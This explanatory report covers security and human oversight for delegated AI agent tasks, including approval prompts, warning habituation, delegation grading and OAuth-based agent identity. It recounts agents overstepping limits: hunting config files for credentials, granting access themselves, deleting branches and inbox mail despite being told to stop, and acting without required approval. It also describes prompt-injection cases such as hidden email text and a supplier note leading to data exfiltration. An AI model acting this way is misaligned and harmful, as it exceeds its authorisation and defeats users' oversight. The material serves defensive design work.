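# Human-centred security for AI agents: safeguards, oversight and governance of delegated tasks

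## AI agents, delegated work and the people who oversee it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to complete a task. People use agents to write and run code, sort mail, fill in forms and move money. A delegated task is work that a person or organisation hands to an agent together with the authority to do it, such as access to a mailbox or the right to run commands on a computer. The security of a delegated task depends partly on the model and the software around it, and partly on what people permit, notice and switch off, and which of them is accountable for the result. Researchers in human-centred security start with what these people can realistically do.

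### One short task, step by step

Suppose a user types, "Find the plumber's invoice in my mail and save it in my tax folder." The language model only produces text, so it cannot open the mailbox itself. A surrounding program, often called a harness, carries out the actions in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is one action that the agent asks software to perform. Here the first output would be a request to search the mail for "plumber". The harness runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The next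 output is a request to open the third message, and the one after that is a request to save its attachment. When the model stops requesting tool calls and produces "I saved the invoice in your tax folder", the loop ends and control returns to the user.

Many safeguards act between the model's request for a tool call and its execution. The harness can run the call, refuse it, or show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action before it runs. The agent's closing message is less useful for spotting problems because, as Bolin notes, a coding agent's main output is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. The invoice task took three tool calls, but a single turn of Codex can involve hundreds.

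### What the user no longer chooses

When a user delegates a task to an AI agent, the user states a goal and the agent selects the actions, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests. A person who receives such a request has to work out what the command would do and whether it belongs to the task. The second question doesn't arise when people choose the action themselves, for example by typing a command or dragging a file to the bin.

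Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a user cannot specify everything beforehand, because new sub-goals emerge while the agent works and outside conditions change. Short instructions such as "fix this bug" also leave most of the user's intent unstated. Even a precise instruction can leave a lot open. For example, whether it is safe to delete every temporary file in a project folder depends on how that particular user works, which a list of forbidden commands cannot capture. The argument still allows for partial specifications, such as a rule confining the agent to one folder, which holds whatever the agent does inside it.

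An action beyond what the user asked for or authorised is overreach, whatever its cause.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a coding agent, and adapts several of the examples from an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. If the tax folder is locked, for example, it might search old mail for a password and use it. In a similar case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such actions are hard to catch because each one looks like sensible problem-solving.

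An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far the effects of an action extend. For example, it might save the invoice in a tax folder that it thinks is private but that the whole office can read. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that treats a resource as a test copy when other people are using it.

Prompt injection hides instructions in content the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. The plumber's email might contain a line in white type telling the agent to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. This can work because the loop puts the user's request and the text of the email into one sequence, and the model processes both. Codex attaches a role to each message in its opening prompt to signal how much weight the content should have, but this does not guarantee that the model will treat it accordingly. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask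 for Permission*, write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data". Users sometimes make the attack easier. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which authorises whatever an attacker has put in the file.

The last case is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. An agent asked only to file an invoice might also switch off the record of its actions so that people can't interfere with a later plan. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for the problem.

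These four causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted remote branches (the shared copies of a team's work in progress) after misinterpreting an instruction. Anthropic counts this as overeagerness, but a misread instruction sounds at least as much like an honest mistake, and someone who sees only the deletion cannot tell which it was. Anthropic says the defence in all four cases is to block the action. That seems right at the time, but the cause matters afterwards, because a badly labelled folder and a hostile email need different repairs. Anthropic gives no count of incidents by cause, so readers cannot tell from the list how common each one is. It is also describing its own product.

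When an agent takes an overeager or mistaken action, the limit it crosses often exists only in the user's mind. Wang and colleagues conclude that agent security will always need people, because intent can only come from them. They found that all 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined, as of April 2026, involve a person somewhere in the security process, and that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs. What vendors ship is weak evidence that the approach works, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the current form of human participation broken. Their finding that none of the 21 systems uses a model to check actions against the user's intent is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's auto mode, which does roughly that.

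### What people do with warnings

Researchers studied how people respond to computer warnings for years before AI agents existed. Their field, usable security, treats human attention as a limited resource, and every warning uses some of it, even a false alarm.

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined the screen on which Android phones then listed the permissions a new app requested. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched people install an app on their own phones, without telling them that the study concerned security. Of the 24 participants, 4 (17%) looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but did not look, and 10 (42%) did not know they were there.

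Comprehension was worse, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents (about 3%) correctly answering all three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow. One question asked about a permission that let an app place phone calls, which appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people who saw that question, 35% knew that the app could place calls and 32% thought it could charge their credit card. The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if the respondent ticked every right option and no wrong one, and just over half of all answers included at least one correct option. A fifth of the laboratory participants could also describe a specific occasion when permissions had made them cancel an installation. So a minority of users do read these screens and act on them, but this doesn't help the rest if each user has to protect their own phone.

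Of the ten people who knew about the permissions but did not look, three said they used to look and had stopped. The likely reason is habituation, a decreased response to repeated stimulation. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, the brain forms a model of a warning on first sight, unconsciously compares later warnings with it, and responds less when they match. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* quotes the abstract of a brain-imaging study that found a dramatic drop in visual processing after only the second exposure.

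Vance and colleagues then measured how habituation affects behaviour. They had students install three apps every weekday for three weeks from an app store they had secretly built. The students first passed a quiz on four permissions that should make them reject an app, such as permission to delete their photos. At the start, the 102 students in the analysis rejected 87% of the risky apps. Three weeks later, students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance rejected 76%. Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings.

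These students knew the rule, and the instructions told them they could lose their course credit if they broke it too often. They also saw fewer than five warnings a day. In an illustration from Wang and colleagues, by contrast, a single request to an agent to reorganise a login system can set off dozens of approval prompts.

Habituation can also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. *Trained to accept?* describes a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, who accepted a consent dialog more blindly the more it resembled a software licence agreement. Users may therefore approve an agent's prompts out of a habit they formed with other software.

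Warnings can be more effective than their critics suggest. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in ordinary use. People clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing sites. For warnings that a site's security certificate had failed a check, the figure was 33% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. Chrome's rate was more than twice Firefox's for much the same problem, which suggests that design matters a great deal. (Wang and colleagues write that people click through more than 90% of certificate warnings, which is closer to laboratory results for older browsers than to either of these field measurements.) False alarms may also matter, since nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while a certificate warning could result merely from a badly configured website.

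Akhawe and Felt also found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see more often. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of approval prompts, though this rate alone is not enough to tell whether users are inattentive or the requests are mostly harmless.

### What automation leaves to people

Overseeing an agent that works for an hour requires sustained attention, unlike responding to a warning, which requires one decision. Engineers encountered this problem decades ago in process plants and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

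People are bad at both. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Two terms from later automation research fit what Bainbridge described. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Bainbridge observed that operators will not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period, so a good record makes them less likely to catch the next failure. Loss of situation awareness means that a person no longer knows what state the system is in. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A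 person who has only been watching and must suddenly take over lacks that feel and acts on minimal information.

Overseers' skills also fade, and they usually have to take over when something abnormal happens, which requires more skill than average. There are hints of this with agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who used coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well.

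Bainbridge argues that if an organisation installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Someone overseeing an AI agent as it makes several hundred tool calls is in much the same position.

Bainbridge bases her argument on experience in industrial plants and on earlier experiments. She advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. This is helpful for agents because, unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent can usually just stop. But stopping an agent does not bring back a payment or message it has already sent.

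### Approving, supervising and reviewing

"A human in the loop" can describe different jobs. One is the approver, who answers a prompt before an action runs. In the invoice task, the user would see a request to open the message and then another to save the attachment. No guarded action runs without consent, but the prompts are repetitive, and repetition produces habituation.

An overseer lets the agent proceed, watches it, and can intervene, which removes the stream of prompts. But the overseer has to spot the wrong folder before the agent saves the file there, and nothing signals when to look. Bainbridge thought people could not sustain this kind of monitoring.

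Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets a person see the whole result at their own pace. It suits actions that are easy to undo, such as moving a file, better than irreversible ones such as forwarding a bank statement. Intending to review carefully may not be enough here either. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, yet did not review it more thoroughly overall.

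People can also act before the work begins. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers and, as Salerno and colleagues summarise, found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. Software can enforce limits set in advance as strictly on the thousandth action as on the first, but they cover only what somebody foresaw.

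An agent can make hundreds of tool calls while its user does something else. Most deployments will need some mixture of people, software and rules, but which arrangement keeps delegated work secure at that volume?

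## Choosing which tasks to delegate and how much freedom to give

People determine much of the security of delegated work before the agent starts, when they choose which parts of a job to hand over. For example, if an agent cannot release payments, nobody has to stop it from releasing a wrong one.

Suppose a company wants a finance assistant, an agent that helps its accounts department. The agent should reconcile supplier invoices by checking each one against the order and the company's records. It should then prepare the payments and send summary totals, but no individual invoices, to an outside auditor. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task, without the payments, to study approval prompts.

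A company can decide more easily about kinds of action, such as reading an invoice or sending a file to someone outside the company, than about whole jobs. "Doing the invoices" is too broad to decide on as a whole because it includes both opening a PDF and moving money. The company can list the kinds of action, ask four questions about each, and then delegate the action, restrict it or keep it for a person.

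### Four questions about each action

Whether to delegate a task, and how much freedom to give the agent, depends on how large the harm could be, whether someone can undo it, whether it affects anyone outside the user's own environment, and how sensitive the data is.

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) judges harm first by how much error the work can tolerate. An agent that carries out financial transactions has less room for mistakes than one that summarises internal meetings. IMDA also separates the severity of a harm from its likelihood, which rises with the complexity of the task and with exposure to outside systems. Suppliers write the invoices that the finance assistant reads, so any invoice could contain a prompt injection. Reading the invoice does no damage in itself, but it makes every action the assistant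 takes afterwards riskier.

Reversibility is hard to grade. In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of agents' actions in phone apps. They started with three grades: instantly reversible, reversible in several steps, and irreversible without outside help. After workshops with 12 experts, they decided this was too simple and added two more. One is for actions that must be reversed before a deadline, such as a message the sender can retract for only two minutes. The other is for actions whose reversibility changes as a process advances, such as an order that the buyer can cancel before shipping but must return afterwards. They also recorded what remains after a reversal. For example, an undone edit to a shared document may still appear in its history.

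In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) grades software tools on three dimensions. Action type is what the tool does, such as read, modify, delete, send or spend. Data sensitivity is whether it handles health, financial, location or other private data. Externality is whether its effects stay in the user's own environment or reach other people, money or the physical world. Separating action type from data sensitivity matters for tasks such as reading a bank record, which changes nothing but exposes private data. Yan has no separate dimension for reversibility, so a deletion gets the same label whether or not a backup exists.

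For the finance assistant, the answers might look like this:

| Kind of action | Possible harm | Can someone undo it? | Effect outside the company | Data sensitivity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and orders | Small | Nothing to undo | None | Moderate | Delegate |
| Match invoices to orders | Small | Yes | None | Moderate | Delegate |
| Draft the payment file | Large if an error slips through | Yes, until release | None before release | High | Restrict |
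| Send totals to the auditor | Moderate | No | Auditor receives company data | Low, if the file holds only totals | Restrict |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Large | Only before the next payment | Supplier may go unpaid | High | Keep |
| Release payments | Large | Rarely | Money leaves the company | High | Keep |

The company keeps an action for a person when the harm could be large and is unlikely to be reversible. It restricts an action if one of the four answers is bad, even if the other three are mild. Averaging the answers would hide the problem with the auditor's email, which looks harmless except that nobody can take it back. Similarly, when several rules cover one action, Yan's software applies the strictest.

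A company could delegate small payments to an agent while leaving large ones to people. In a worked example in *Provable Compliance* (2026), a procurement agent may review invoices and propose payments, but needs separate authority to pay. That authority covers approved cloud services, up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. In a second example, two people must approve a file of bank payments. Both examples illustrate a proposed protocol and are not evidence that the caps are right, so another company could reasonably set different limits.

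Dayos, which sells business automation, told IMDA that it used this kind of grading when it handed its internal IT requests to an agent. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the mildest 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and people handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos's account shows that the method is workable and reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rate, so it does not establish that the method is safe.

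### How much freedom to give

A restriction can leave an agent with more or less freedom. An agent with the least freedom only suggests an action, and a person carries it out. One with more freedom acts after a person approves, or acts without asking within set limits. One with the most freedom acts and writes a report that a person reads later. The finance assistant could match invoices and report the results, draft payments within limits (for example, only for known suppliers and matched invoices), and email the auditor after approval. It could only suggest changes to bank details.

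Scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. For present-day agents the framework adopts the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which measures autonomy by the role left to the user:

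- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
- An observer can watch and use an emergency off-switch, but nothing else.

An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues describes the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, notes that Morris and colleagues expect more capable systems to have higher levels of autonomy. The two scales are easy to confuse. "Consultant" on the Morris scale means an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it, whereas on the Feng scale it means a user who advises an agent that is already running the project. A company that buys a "consultant-level"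 agent should ask which scale the seller means.

Both scales give one level to a whole agent, which is useful for describing a product, but the finance assistant needs different levels for different tasks, such as matching invoices and changing bank details. Autonomy also doesn't measure how much an agent is able to do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but has only a calculator. IMDA calls the range of possible actions the action-space and treats it separately from autonomy. A company can therefore make an agent safer by removing a tool, without adding supervision.

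### What a model can handle and what a task warrants

How much freedom to give a model depends on more than its ability to work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these durations are not directly comparable with METR's estimate, which measures how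 long a task would take a person rather than how long the model runs.

Some of the gap is probably waste, as the word "overhang" suggests, but a 50% success rate is good enough only when failures do little harm. A programmer can throw away a bad draft of some code, while a company that pays the wrong supplier has to ask for its money back. A better model would make that error less likely, but the money would be just as hard to recover.

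Feng and colleagues therefore argue that developers should treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They think agents that act only on request suit high-stakes work that demands expertise, and agents that merely seek approval suit work with many low-stakes decisions. Their proposed test of autonomy doesn't quite fit this view, because it measures what an agent can do, based on the least human help it needs to reach a set success rate. A company could use the result as an upper limit on the agent's freedom, and give it less wherever the answers to the four questions justify it.

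### Hard cases

Steps that each look harmless can combine to cause harm. Hossain and colleagues describe a supplier's note whose hidden instructions lead the finance assistant to copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The assistant then asks to send the file to the auditor. The company allows the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would disclose information the company wanted to withhold.

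The table leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that the file holds only totals. A more cautious company would grade each outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent could have put into it. The auditor's email would then count as highly sensitive, unless ordinary software calculated the totals and the agent could not change the attachment. Small payments can add up in the same way, which is a reason to set a monthly cap as well as a limit on each payment.

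The same weakness affects Anthropic's risk figures. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents for risk on a scale of 1 to 10. Only 0.8% of the actions were judged irreversible, but that is still about 8,000. Claude also scored each call in isolation, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the scores do not reflect the combined effect of a series of calls. One group of calls, for automated cryptocurrency trading, received an average risk score of 2.2. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, but a person whose savings were at stake would probably score them higher.

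Other actions are reversible in principle, but nobody reverses them in time. For example, a person can correct a draft payment only if they check it before that evening's bank run. So the company should compare how long an action stays reversible with how long a mistake is likely to go unnoticed. Dayos lets its agent handle access requests because it considers them fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's decisions biweekly. But if the agent gives someone access to the wrong folder, they may read its contents before anyone withdraws the access. Dayos reserves "permission modifications" for people, so the label a request receives can determine whether the agent or a person handles it.

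Vague tasks are a different problem. "Deal with the overdue invoices" could mean listing them, writing to the suppliers or paying. Yan gives the example of an agent that reads the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which may well be useful but is still overreach. Asking the four questions can show that bank data is sensitive, but not whether the user wanted the agent to read it. Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners firmly reject actions that go outside the intended scope or involve sensitive data.

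An agent can sometimes ask for clarification when a request is vague or incomplete. Anthropic reports that this was the reason for 13% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, but cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. A safer way to begin is to have the agent only suggest a plan, and then grade the actions in it. An organisation that often repeats a task can also narrow it permanently. In another of IMDA's case studies, the Singaporean bank OCBC uses agents to draft memos about the source of private-banking clients' wealth. Each agent either extracts data, drafts or checks, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it, and people make the final decision.

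### How fine the grades should be

Asking many more than four questions about a task may not help more. Zhang and colleagues' final taxonomy has 10 categories divided into 35 types. They trained annotators to use it and had two people label each sequence of phone actions. The two agreed on reversibility only 55.5% of the time, but they agreed 95.0% of the time on an overall impact level with three options: let the agent do it, confirm first, or do it yourself.

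This suggests that people can agree about what an agent should be free to do while disagreeing about the reasons. However, the 95% may be too high, because the team also labelled two existing datasets in which more than nine out of ten tasks had minimal impact, and two annotators need little skill to agree on such easy cases.

Using a model to do the grading saves labour but introduces errors. Yan's classifier matched all the human action labels for 69.0% of 100 unseen tools, and the main label for 90.0%. In a simulation on the full set of 120 labelled tools, a rule banning a certain type of action missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so results might be better on ordinary ones. But the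 classifier reads only a tool's general description, so it gives an email to a colleague and an email to a stranger the same grade.

Too much caution also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people to record phone actions that they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Even among these actions, annotators wanted to carry out only 23.9% themselves. They would let an agent do another 49.3% after checking with them, and the rest without asking. A company that refused to delegate any action with a conceivable downside would lose most of the benefit of having an agent. Having the agent ask about every action would strain people's attention, as the research on warnings suggests. Feng and colleagues add that human intervention can make the result worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

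The drug company MSD saves effort by reviewing some agents less thoroughly than others. It told IMDA that it sorts agents into five levels, with a quick review for the lowest and a full technical review for the highest. The finance assistant's owners could do much the same within a single job. They can quickly agree to let it read invoices and to stop it from releasing payments, then spend their time on the payment file and the auditor's email.

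## Giving the agent an identity and a set of permissions

Suppose a company decides that its finance assistant may read invoices but not release payments. That decision has no effect until software enforces it. To enforce it, the payment system has to identify requests from the assistant and have a rule about what the assistant may do.

### Borrowed accounts and the confused deputy

The quickest way to connect an agent to a payment system is to give it an existing account, such as the finance director's or a shared administrator account. If the agent uses the director's account, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the director's. The system will let the agent do anything the director is permitted to do, including releasing payments, even if the agent's instructions forbid it.

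Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone steers a trusted program into using its privileges on behalf of a person who doesn't have them. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, gives an example from a test of a workplace assistant whose job was to file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. Although nobody had attacked the agent or told it to do so, within seconds it skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself.

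A hidden instruction in a supplier's invoice could manipulate the finance assistant in the same way. If the assistant were using an administrator's account, the attempt would succeed, and the log would show an ordinary change by an administrator, with no record of who prompted it.

Vuppala describes a single test, so his article does not show how often this happens. But *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST that draws on public comments and discussions with industry, reports that two practices that make it possible are common: people give agents their own passwords, and agents on a personal computer run under the user's account. NIST objects that nobody can then prove whether the person or the agent carried out a transaction, which matters especially in finance and health care.

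NIST also warns against long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Anyone who has a key can use it, the key usually gives access to the whole service, and developers often leave keys in configuration files and logs. The agent in Anthropic's log that hit an authentication error searched such files for credentials.

### A credential for one task

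NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. Much of what this requires already exists in OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without knowing the person's password. An authorization server issues the program a token, a piece of data that the program presents to a service when requesting access.

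*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways of acting for someone else. Under impersonation, the service receiving the token cannot tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the agent is acting for the person.

Suppose a clerk asks the finance assistant to prepare this week's payments. With delegation, the exchange would work like this:

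1. The assistant's software sends the authorization server one token that identifies the clerk (the subject) and another that identifies the assistant (the actor).
2. It names the service it wants to use, here the payment system, and the scope it wants, here creating drafts.
3. The server checks both tokens against the company's policy and issues a new token that identifies both parties.
4. The payment system checks the new token, creates the draft and logs that the assistant acted for the clerk.

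Even if the clerk has the right to release payments, the new token need not include that right. The token can also expire quickly, and one example in the standard lasts a minute.

A company can adopt Token Exchange and still end up with impersonation, because the standard makes the actor's token optional and lets the server decide whether to record both identities. The company should therefore check what its logs contain. A program that asks for several scopes at several services is asking for every scope at every service, so a single request to read invoices and write drafts could also cover writing to the invoice archive. Using separate tokens avoids this. The exchange also does not tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling the clerk's access may leave the assistant with a working token. This is another reason to keep the new token's lifetime short.

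A scope is often just a word or two, such as "payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) allows finer control by adding a field, authorization_details, for the details of a request. In one of the standard's examples, the field describes a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant at a specific bank account. If the finance assistant held a token for that payment, a prompt injection could not redirect the money to a different account, provided the payment system checked every detail.

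Token Exchange identifies who is acting for whom, and Rich Authorization Requests narrow what the agent may do. As Biometric Update points out, neither standard determines what a clerk may delegate. The organisation must decide this, and the receiving system must enforce it. In Vuppala's design, the user confirms a single request, and the record names the agent, the user's account, the dashboard and the one permitted action. The agent can use that authority once, and the authority expires if unused. A separate service holds the credential for changing access and takes the details from the approved record, not from anything the agent writes.

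The standards are weaker when one agent passes work to another. Token Exchange allows a token to list earlier actors, but *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has no common rules for preserving and checking the list as work passes between agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) likewise finds no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token. Both are drafts that propose their own remedies, not agreed standards. NIST's guidance is also at an early stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026.

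### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Once a system can recognise the agent, someone has to set the agent's permissions. In their survey of 21 proposed systems, Michael and Roesner divide this process into three stages, which they call specification, derivation and enforcement. For example, a user might say, "Don't send company files to anyone except our auditor."

In most of the 21 proposals, the user first has to state the policy. Some systems offer a fixed list of choices, such as "always", "once" and "never". Others accept an ordinary sentence, and still others require rules in a special notation. In the remaining five proposals, a model predicts the policy from the task.

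The software then has to derive a machine rule, in which "our auditor" becomes an email address and "send" covers every tool that can move a file out of the company. A choice from a fixed list can serve as the rule directly, but a sentence has to be interpreted, usually by a model, which can get it wrong. Yan's software uses a classifier to label tools, and the labels determine which rules cover each tool. The classifier gave ten clear-cut tools the same labels on each of ten runs, but its action labels for five of ten difficult tools changed between runs. A rule could therefore block a tool one day and miss it the next. Yan's software prevents this by storing the first answer, though the stored answer may be wrong.

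At the enforcement stage, the software has to check each tool call against the rule. Enforcement is deterministic if ordinary code compares the recipient with the permitted address, because the code gives the same answer every time. Alternatively, a model can judge the call, or the software can ask the user. Yan's software is a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools that forwards each call, blocks it or prompts the user. It prompts the user when a rule is missing or the model's judgement is uncertain.

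No such check enforces an instruction in the agent's prompt. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction changed which outputs the model was likely to produce, but no software checked the deletions against it. If the agent's credential had allowed only reading, the mail server would have refused every deletion the agent attempted. Instructions are still worth writing because they can reduce the number of bad attempts, but they do not limit what an attempt can do.

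### What the proposals and products offer

Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the 21 proposals they surveyed. Twelve proposals try to reduce the user's effort. Eleven specify policies in a formal notation, which has an exact meaning and which software can analyse. Twelve use deterministic enforcement, which the survey defines to include asking the user. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal fully achieves all three aims.

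The aims conflict because a sentence is easy to write but needs interpretation, while an exact rule is more work for the user. Michael and Roesner still think a combination is achievable, and their own lists suggest that FORGE comes closer than they acknowledge. They place it under all three headings because its users write policies in ordinary language, its rules are formal, and ordinary code enforces them. However, FORGE relies on a model to translate the user's sentence into the formal rule. If the model made a mistake, the code would reliably enforce the wrong policy.

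None of the proposals includes a proof that its enforcement code is correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. A company that replaces its auditor, for example, needs to update permissions the same day.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, using test accounts and folders. The products mostly asked for approval again and again, or let a model decide with little control for the user:

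- ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.
- Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Users could not switch the behaviour off except by blocking the tool.
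- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked before using a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it, and the user could not withdraw it within the app.
- Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automated review, which was off by default. Switching it on applied it to every tool in the session.

These products are closed and change often, so some of the details may already be out of date. Creating an unsent draft is also fairly harmless. But "Needs approval" sounds like a promise that a person will decide, and a user who relies on that label has no reason to look for actions that nobody approved.

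### When people write their own rules

A standing rule is a user's advance decision to allow a class of actions, require the agent to ask first, or forbid them. Standing rules seem like a good alternative to repeated prompts because the user can think once, calmly, before the agent starts. Yan tested this idea with 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry.

The participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. It attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport, adding travel insurance, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, posting publicly about the trip, buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

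Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. The second had an automated reviewer, a model that had examined each action before the study. It allowed eight and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set four standing rules before the day began, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

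| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed most necessary actions under all three designs. Standing rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

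The rules were weak mainly because most of them left the decision open. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, "allow" rules let through only 15, and participants personally approved the other 133.

Participants had a sensible reason to choose "ask" so often, because the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass. But this does not fully explain their choices. Both actions in the private-information category were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not know which actions would come up, and "ask" probably looked like the careful choice.

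It is harder to explain why people who had written rules then approved more overreach. The number of prompts cannot be the reason, because they saw fewer than the people who approved every action. The strictest participants had used "never" and therefore saw no prompt, but that does not fully explain the difference either. When the actions settled by rules are included, 60% of overreach still went ahead among people who had written rules, against 40% among those who approved every action. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that they had already made the important decision, and treated the prompt as a sign that their rules were working, though Yan's data cannot confirm this.

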